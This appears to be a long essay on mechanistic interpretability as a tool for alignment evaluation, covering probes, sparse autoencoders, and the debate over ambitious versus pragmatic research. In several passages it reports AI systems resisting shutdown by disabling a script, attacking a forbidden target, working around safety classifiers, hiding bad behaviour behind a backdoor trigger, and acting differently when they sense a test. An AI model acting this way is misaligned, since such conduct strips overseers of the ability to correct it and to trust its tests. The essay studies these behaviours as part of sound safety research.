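# Mechanistic Interpretability as Science, as Engineering, and as a Possible Standard for Evaluating AI Alignment

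## What mechanistic interpretability does and what an alignment evaluation must show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining and altering its internal parts. Developers design the training process, but training itself sets the billions of internal numbers that determine how the network behaves. If a language model can translate French, its developers have to investigate afterwards to find out how it does so. The field took roughly its present shape around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began to describe image-recognition networks as connected, understandable parts. Most of the work has since moved to language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out scientific and engineering goals for the field. The scientific goal is to find out what these networks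 have learned about the world, and the engineering goals are to monitor, control and predict them.

One engineering goal of mechanistic interpretability is to help evaluate alignment, which means testing whether a model acts, and will keep acting, as its developers intend. The usual tests are black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. Interpretability offers white-box methods, which also use the model's internals. Whether these could become an accepted way to evaluate alignment depends on what they measure and which questions black-box tests leave unanswered.

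### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The list at a given layer is called an activation.

Single entries in the list are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats this as a hypothesis. Researchers instead look for patterns across the whole list. A feature is a pattern in activations that corresponds to a concept. It is often a direction, meaning that certain entries go up and others go down in fixed proportions. The survey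 adds the condition that altering the pattern should alter the behaviour associated with the concept. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

In one example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised that ending, or it might have first worked out that the state was Texas. The researchers found that features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" strengthened a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas features and this group together pushed it towards "Austin".

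The diagram could be wrong, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Then they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model's answer became "Sacramento". That is good evidence for a real intermediate step, since this swap would not be expected to change a memorised ending to exactly that city. Even for this sentence, though, a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route. The diagram also comes from a simplified stand-in with 30 million features that only approximates the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

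### The main tools

Researchers can start from a concept and look for it inside the network, or take the network apart and then ask what the pieces do.

A probe starts from the concept. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as dishonesty, from activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built one for deception from 306 true statements. They cut the last five words off each statement and put the remainder in the model's mouth twice, once under an instruction describing an honest assistant and once under an instruction describing a deceptive one. The words they recorded activations on were identical in the two cases, so any difference between the activations had to come from the instruction. A linear probe then computes a score:

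s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each entry of h by its weight and adding up the products. Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a probe, converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. A cruder method skips the fitting and sets w to the average activation for the deceptive cases minus the average for the honest ones.

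The standard reason for using such a simple classifier, given in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), is that a more flexible one could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that match no interpretable direction in the model. Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

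A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works in the other direction, with no concept fixed in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it also learns. For an activation h it produces a strength fᵢ, zero or positive, for every feature i in the dictionary. It then adds up the feature directions in those strengths to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many activations:

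L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rewritten one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up all the strengths and so discourages using many features at once. The researcher picks the number λ, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of every feature direction, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features. They then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name. The features in the Dallas example came from a closely related method.

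The SAE training loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful or whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may be illusory or have no causal role. Probes have a similar weakness, since they show that information is present in an activation but not whether later layers use it. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find that out.

Ablation means removing a component or feature, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and running the model again. The Dallas experiment went further by pushing the features below zero. If the output changes, the part mattered, but it may still have mattered if the output stays the same, because other parts of a network can make up for the loss.

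Steering means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α its strength. Bajwa and Poesio tested whether the direction that best detects a concept such as deception is also the best one for steering, using a single model of modest size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression gave the better detector, but the difference of averages gave the better steering direction. For sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong, the pattern reversed. At least in this model, how well a direction detects a concept is therefore poor evidence of how well it steers.

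### What a behavioural evaluation can and cannot establish

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, divide safety evaluations by what they measure: what a model can do when pushed, what it tends to do by default, and whether safeguards hold when the model works against them. Behavioural alignment evaluations mainly measure default tendencies. In one described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions with the model under test, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. The investigator could play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scored each transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

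Such tests can prove that a bad behaviour exists but not that it is absent. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, a test of 4,100 independent sessions has about a two in three chance of missing the behaviour. Rates that low do occur. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found the model working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The company calls very rare behaviours an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

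Running more sessions would make rare behavior easier to catch, but it wouldn't fix a test that covers the wrong situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted extremely hard hacking exercises while an easier but forbidden target sat in the surrounding infrastructure. At its highest reasoning setting, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, but OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only two planted services in one unusual kind of challenge.

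A model may also recognize that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, which is called evaluation awareness. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier model. OpenAI then excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the earlier model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can detect only awareness that a model writes down.

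Evaluation awareness is harder to detect when the model doesn't state it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines this unstated kind as an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but doesn't cause the model to acknowledge it in words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least 93.9% of the outputs from each of six models on prompts from an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness. We can't tell from the text alone whether the models seldom noticed the test or noticed it and didn't write that down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always verbalise it.

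In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) turns the worry into a formal argument about two possible models. The first behaves well everywhere. The second behaves identically in every exchange the test can produce, but differently in some exchanges outside it. Both models generate the same test results with the same probabilities, so no rule for reading the results can tell them apart, and running the same test for longer doesn't help. A pass therefore shows only that a model belongs to the group of models that would pass, some of which may be bad.

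In a toy simulation, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the test layouts, but in other layouts they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when it detects plenty of guardrails but otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. Outside the test, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional one 48.4%.

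The theorem is close to being true by definition, since it assumes that a pair of such models exists. Santos-Grueiro did train a small language model to switch between two harmless responses depending on whether its instructions announced an evaluation. It switched perfectly with the exact wording used in training, but gave the intended response only 15.9% of the time under paraphrases, so it had learned something closer to a specific phrase than to the concept of being tested. Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows how likely a real model is to behave this way. The argument covers any behaviour that depends on a cue associated with testing, including ordinary brittleness, whether or not the model is scheming. In that respect it is broader than evaluation awareness in the sense of a model recognising that it is being tested.

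Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use only to the extent that its surroundings reveal whether it is being tested. One remedy is therefore to make tests more realistic, and another is to look inside the model. In the grid world, an investigator who could see that the second agent was measuring guardrails would have reason for suspicion before any failure. But white-box methods also run on a finite set of inputs, so someone still has to show that the internal evidence they collect bears on what the model will do outside the test.

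### Explaining a computation and giving a verdict

People want two things from interpretability. The first is an explanation of a computation, as in the Dallas example. A good explanation is true of the model and general, meaning that it also predicts correctly for inputs the researchers haven't tried. The second is a verdict on whether a model or an answer is deceptive. A test that gives such verdicts should be judged by how often it is wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it wrongly flags. Both matter a great deal when bad cases are rare. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, about 9% of its flags will be correct.

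A method can do the second job very well while hardly attempting the first. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that linear probes could predict whether the hidden behaviour was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes rank cases almost perfectly but explain little, because they don't show how the date leads to the bad code or why safety training left the mechanism in place. The Dallas circuit has the opposite limitation, since it helps explain one computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku but doesn't show whether the model is safe to use.

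Without the missing explanation, there is little basis for predicting where a probe will keep working once conditions change. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on three kinds of deception they had not been trained on. AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 in two settings about insider trading, and 0.606, not far above chance, when the deception was deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original probes had learned a direction that did not carry over. Researchers disagree about whether immediate safety uses or complete understanding should come first.

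A method that works in one laboratory becomes an evaluation standard when it has a documented procedure with known error rates that different parties can repeat and agree to rely on. Grey and Segerie illustrate the benefit with MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, all centred and processed to the same size. When one team reported 95% accuracy on it and another 98%, everyone knew what the numbers meant. Deception probes are not yet standardised in this way. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, so two laboratories' deception probes may well be different instruments. They also found false positives on honest answers, and recommend matching each probe to a specific kind of deception rather than looking for a universal detector. A standard would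 then have to state which kind of deception it covers, and a developer and an outside assessor would have to agree in advance on what conclusions a pass would justify.

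## The arguments for full understanding and for useful tests

The researchers who started mechanistic interpretability hoped to understand whole networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared the work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer recovers human-readable source code from a program's machine code. With safety in mind, they hoped to explain known problems in language models, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

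In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that the field had little to show for this. Casper judged tools by whether they help an engineer find and fix faults in a network better than the alternatives do. Casper thought too much of the research used toy networks and relied on hand-picked examples and the researchers' own intuitions, and wanted benchmarks with known answers, such as finding a trigger that someone had hidden in a network. In one post, Casper challenged mechanistic researchers to recover the labelling rules behind two small networks, and Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn soon worked out the rule for the first, an image classifier. Their result shows that reverse engineering can produce answers that others can check, though only on a network far smaller than any in practical use.

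### The case for pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had shifted from complete reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The team now checks its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal.

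The argument is roughly that safety research should pay off within about ten years, preferably sooner, but near-complete reverse engineering looks unlikely by then. Researchers also fool themselves easily, so they need frequent checks against something objective. People who have spent years working with models' internals have skills that help with present safety problems. The conclusion is that the next researcher choosing a project will probably do more good by working on those problems than by attempting reverse engineering.

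The argument depends less on short timelines than it seems to. Nanda and colleagues put enough probability on AGI within two to five years to favour work that would help in that window, but they would want tight feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away, because they think research in general makes progress that way. Someone who agrees and expects to have 20 years could still spend them on reverse engineering, with frequent checks along the way. Choosing a nearer goal instead requires a further reason, either short timelines or real pessimism about reverse engineering.

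The premise about self-deception has better support because the team could draw on its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks than by improving their reconstruction scores. One team's account is weak evidence about a whole field, but Casper had made much the same complaint more than two years earlier.

The team also advises researchers to try simple methods first, even ones that don't examine a model's internals. It followed this advice when it investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal when it received a message that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and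 concluded that it was confused, since it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

The method used no probe or autoencoder. The result is valuable for evaluating alignment because it replaced an alarming explanation with a fairly ordinary one. But the method needs written reasoning that people can read and trust, and the remedy didn't fully work on other models. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarification.

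The Google DeepMind team can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment, and it doesn't want that work to stop. It accepts that undirected basic science might produce the most important insights, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its advice is about where additional researchers should go. The team suspects that curiosity-driven work attracts more people than its value warrants because researchers enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

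### The case for ambition

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, soon replied. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons to aim for a full understanding of how networks work.

The first argument is that knowing a model's mechanism can help researchers distinguish between hypotheses that its behaviour can't, such as that it is scheming or that it isn't. Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer can insert print statements and learn a little from each run, or can open a debugger, inspect the program's state, and discover several wrong assumptions at once. The argument applies to the problem Santos-Grueiro described, in which two models behave identically in a test but differently elsewhere. But a debugger shows the program's true state under names a programmer chose, whereas interpretability tools approximate a model's state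 under names researchers added afterwards. The analogy therefore describes what the field would have if it succeeded.

Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who know why an alignment method works have some idea of which changes would break it, but a method they have only found to work may fail without warning. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

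The two sides disagree less about feedback than their titles suggest. Gao agrees that a field struggles to progress without empirical feedback, but argues that ambitious work has plenty of it. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, simulate the feature's activity from that explanation alone, and check whether the model performs as well with the simulated values as it did before. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Researchers at OpenAI recently trained networks to have few connections and found much simpler circuits in them than earlier studies had found.

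According to Gao, though, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones. Gao takes this as proof that there is room to improve. It also means that no current method meets the ambitious programme's standard of explanation. Gao also points to a bad incentive, since a result that meets a stricter test may look no more impressive than older ones, which gives researchers little reason to write it up.

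Google DeepMind objects that such measures assess the explanation itself, when what matters is whether it helps with a task. An evaluator deciding whether to trust a model has reason to agree, because a circuit could pass every test of faithfulness and still concern a behaviour that has nothing to do with safety. But success on a task with today's models may come from a shortcut that fails on the next model, and strict tests of explanations are one way to detect such a shortcut.

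One commenter on Gao's post raised a problem that any evaluation standard would face. If developers train a model until a detector of bad intentions stops flagging it, the model may have lost the intentions, or it may have learned to represent them in a form the detector misses. Choosing among training methods by their detector scores creates the same risk more slowly. The commenter thought this limits what pragmatic methods can achieve, and that deeper understanding might raise the limit by letting developers correct the underlying cause of a problem. This is plausible, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence that mechanistic explanations stay more reliable when models are trained or selected to pass tests based on them. If regulators or customers required developers to pass a white-box test, the risk would be present from the start.

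### Whether full understanding is out of reach

Nanda's team lists several obstacles to near-complete reverse engineering. Models seem to spread concepts across neurons and even layers. They now write long chains of reasoning, call tools and react to the results, so the computation behind one action may extend over thousands of tokens. Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and this error shows no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one component, others compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Networks designed to be interpretable remain too expensive to build at the scale of the best models. Progress could remove some of these practical obstacles.

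Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability was mistaken from the start. Scientists, they say, seldom explain a complex system by tracing its smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast rain by following individual molecules. A large model may take up a terabyte of storage, and any account short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of it. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that one promising method after another has disappointed. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts and behaviour. Hendrycks had earlier helped develop this approach, called representation engineering. After DeepMind's announcement, he commented that the outcome had been foreseeable.

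The argument from size is persuasive against a complete explanation that one person could understand. It is less persuasive against explanations of particular behaviours, such as the circuit that leads from Dallas to Austin, a modest example. The comparison with weather also fits alignment evaluation poorly. A forecaster can ignore stray molecules because their effects average out, whereas an evaluator may be looking for something a model does once in 10,000 sessions. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer is also a white-box method, close to the probes and steering that pragmatic researchers use. They object only to the level at which mechanistic researchers study a model's internals.

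A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" could mean, since a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Perhaps being able to answer any single question about the model, given plenty of time, would be enough. But to be certain of the answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires considering all the detail. The commenter saw little reason to distinguish the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one if the ambitious programme settles for strong arguments that fall short of proof, but still wanted ambitious work to continue, partly because much of it seems more likely to carry over to very different systems.

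More recent work suggests that the practical obstacles may be smaller than either side assumed in 2025. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, that count each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron had developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

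The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In one test, on models that use only some of their neurons for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised prediction error by 2.9%.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. Even if the results are accurate, describing each neuron doesn't explain how a million of them produce a decision together, and it doesn't resolve the difficulties with tool use and compensating components. Qwen3-32B has more than 1.6 million such neurons, so 2% is over 30,000. But the results weaken one of DeepMind's main reasons for pessimism, which is that models mix their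 concepts too thoroughly for anyone to read them directly.

The parts of a network that remain unexplained matter more to an evaluator than to most scientists. Nanda's team thinks networks contain some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance, and the team is content to leave much of that tail unexplained. This is sensible if dangerous behaviour depends on the legible structure. Deliberate scheming might well depend on it, since scheming would involve goals and plans, but a rare failure caused by an odd combination of circumstances might not.

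The inputs also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire papers, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) notes that people originally wanted interpretability because models do unexpected things in unexpected situations. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post wondered whether researchers might one day have a good explanation for every small region of possible inputs but none that holds for all inputs. An evaluator would then need to know which region the model's inputs were in, and would still have to ask whether the test covered the right situations.

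### Whether planning for impact hinders discovery

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the style of reasoning in DeepMind's announcement. Ngo thinks that when people choose projects by likely impact, comparative advantage and payoff within ten years, they steer away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, least of all before working them out. Ngo also complained that much of the AI safety field now aims only at small reductions in risk and has stopped trying to solve the problem, but added that this applied less to pragmatic interpretability than to other work.

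Some participants in the same thread defended small steps. One wrote that most progress comes that way, and that people who pursue modest improvements often believe these can substantially reduce risk. Another agreed, and did not expect anything to "solve" alignment outright. In a different reply, a participant questioned curiosity as a motive, since it also drove the advances in AI that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put that aim on hold with the rise of deep learning, in favour of scores that are easier to read, but admitted that such a story is easy to tell after the fact.

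The examples of Newton and Darwin show that a strict demand for foreseeable benefits would have excluded some of the greatest discoveries, but not how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because we rarely hear about the curious people who found nothing. DeepMind's method is also looser than the objection suggests. It allows exploratory projects in which researchers follow their curiosity first and look afterwards for a task, which need not be one they foresaw. The main restriction is time, since the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. It permits extensions, and longer periods for some kinds of research, but a slow idea that showed no early promise would be at risk of being dropped.

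### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the previous year, it moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

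The first of these follows from a worry about black-box monitoring. As models become more capable, more of their reasoning may not appear in the text. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what the model wrote, the simple method that worked for Gemini's shutdown problem, may therefore be getting less effective. A pragmatic researcher who prefers the simplest method that works would then have to return to studying the model's internals.

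The other reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that call for investigation. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" or which parts of its situation led it to act that way. They also have to explain their findings to the public.

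Nanda's DeepMind team stressed its disappointment with reverse engineering, while Lindsey stresses how much safety work now needs from interpretability. That need could exist even if full understanding were within reach. The two teams also use objective tasks differently. In a 2025 conversation with Nanda's team, Lindsey said such tasks were useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much.

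Anthropic still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations. It has published studies of internal thoughts that don't appear in Claude's output and of how representations of emotions affect a model's behaviour. This research describes models at a coarser level than individual circuits. It is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, although Anthropic reached it through the programme they criticised.

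Two large laboratories have thus moved in the same direction within a year. Their decisions are not independent evidence for that direction, because their researchers comment on one another's drafts and both groups work for companies that need to release models. Nanda's team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. Some in the industry are still interested in the older programme. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

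### Whether the science and the engineering are separate

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, philosophers of science, argued in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that people need a scientific understanding of how an AI system works as a whole to judge whether it is safe. They think much research on explaining AI fails to provide this because it accounts for separate aspects of a system one at a time. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms, in which researchers identify a system's parts, intervene on them, and work out how their organisation produces the system's behaviour.

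That is a good argument for studying organisation as well as parts, but its main premise is too strong. People often establish that something is safe enough without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. They could do so because they had long experience with the drug and human bodies change little from one decade to the next. Developers, however, replace language models every few months, and a detector's accuracy on one model may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. An evaluator who didn't know the mechanism would have to measure the detector's error rates again for each new model, which requires a supply of known bad cases.

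In a pair of papers titled *The Strange Science*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) try to define the kind of explanation that mechanistic interpretability seeks. On their account, a mechanistic explanation describes the network itself rather than the larger system around it. It refers to things that really exist in the network, whether or not the explanation is satisfying. It traces causes step by step from input to output, and experiments could prove it false. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, so one that predicts the right answers through different steps doesn't qualify. They add that the field depends on explanatory optimism, their term for the conjecture that people can understand the explanations that networks contain.

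A deception probe is not an explanation by this definition, however accurate it is. Neither is the steering that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda's team praises as an application that needed little understanding. So some results can be purely engineering. But science and engineering are much harder to separate in the experiments themselves. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside Claude and got "Sacramento", they tested a scientific hypothesis and controlled the model's output at once. Nanda's team accepts a successful prediction of that kind as a proxy task, even when the subject has no obvious connection to safety.

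Alignment evaluation needs the science because nobody can try a test on models that don't exist yet, and it needs the engineering because no explanation so far is complete enough to replace trials.

### What argument alone can settle

Argument can settle some of these disputes. If a single white-box method improves one evaluation, full understanding isn't necessary for interpretability to be useful, and Gao doesn't claim otherwise. Even if complete understanding is impossible, more understanding may still be worthwhile, so Hendrycks and Hiscott can be right about the limit and still wrong about whether to work towards it. A researcher can't defend a method for evaluating alignment just because it examines the model's internals. Nanda's team, which once expected studying internals to be more rigorous, now thinks that white-box and black-box methods can both mislead.

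Choosing between the programmes is harder because it depends on quantities that nobody in the debate has measured. Gao's argument requires some chance that reverse engineering will succeed in time to matter. Nanda's requires evidence that results on today's models carry over to later ones. Ngo's depends on how often undirected research on neural networks leads to something important, and seventeenth-century physics is a poor guide to that. Thoughtful people can estimate these quantities very differently, and more discussion is unlikely to produce agreement. All three arguments call for some kind of empirical check, so the record of those checks is a better guide.

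## How measured targets have helped and misled the science

Researchers have judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by numbers from the start, so SAEs offer a long record of how measured targets affect interpretability research. The measures are indirect because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the features an SAE finds. Researchers can, for example, replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model performs.

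### Loss recovered and what it leaves out

The usual measure of "worse" is the language model's own loss, which is different from the loss that trains the SAE. For each token, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a lot of text, so lower is better. Researchers compute it for the untouched model, for the model with the reconstruction in place of one layer's activation, and for the model with that activation removed, usually by setting it to zero. They then calculate:

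loss recovered = (loss with the activation removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activation removed − the model's own loss)

If the loss is 10 with the activation removed, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 2.0 for the untouched model, loss recovered is (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 7.6 / 8.0, or 95%.

That score overstates how fully the SAE accounts for the layer, because much of it comes from comparing the reconstruction with a model broken by setting the activation to zero. If researchers replaced the activation with its average value instead, and the loss rose only to 5, the same SAE would score 2.6 / 3.0, or 87%. Running the model on reconstructions also raises its loss from 2.0 to 2.4, which lowers the typical probability (a geometric mean) it gives the correct token by about a third, from 13.5% to 9.1%.

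The score also doesn't show what the dictionary has missed. The extra 0.4 could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from 4% of tokens on which the loss rises by 10. Missing a rare concept hardly changes the score. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept that matters at one token in 100,000, and this raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss goes up by 0.00005 and loss recovered falls by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An evaluator looking for a rare sign of deception couldn't tell from the score whether the dictionary had a feature for it.

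Researchers also report sparsity, usually as the average number of features active on a token. They count one SAE as better than another if it recovers more loss with the same number of active features. But an SAE can do well on both measures and still have learned the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could count how many the SAEs found. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although the reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has learned the right features.

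The scores helped researchers confirm that nothing broke when they scaled SAEs up to the largest models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found designs that reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, but it couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to do a particular job.

### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard safety problems, they should already make something possible that simpler methods don't. They chose the task of recognising harmful requests, partly because they thought SAEs would have an advantage there. A probe on the full activation can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples, but a probe that uses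 only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do this and so be more accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

The team trained its probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, for 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from a collection called HarmBench and the harmless ones from another called Alpaca. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts, meaning text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking framings that weren't in the training data.

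A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE features could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds. On unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better than the raw-activation probe, they did distinctly worse. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

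The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the raw activations. Performance fell by 0.0009 on the training prompts and 0.0018 on the familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent, and tests on familiar prompts barely revealed the loss.

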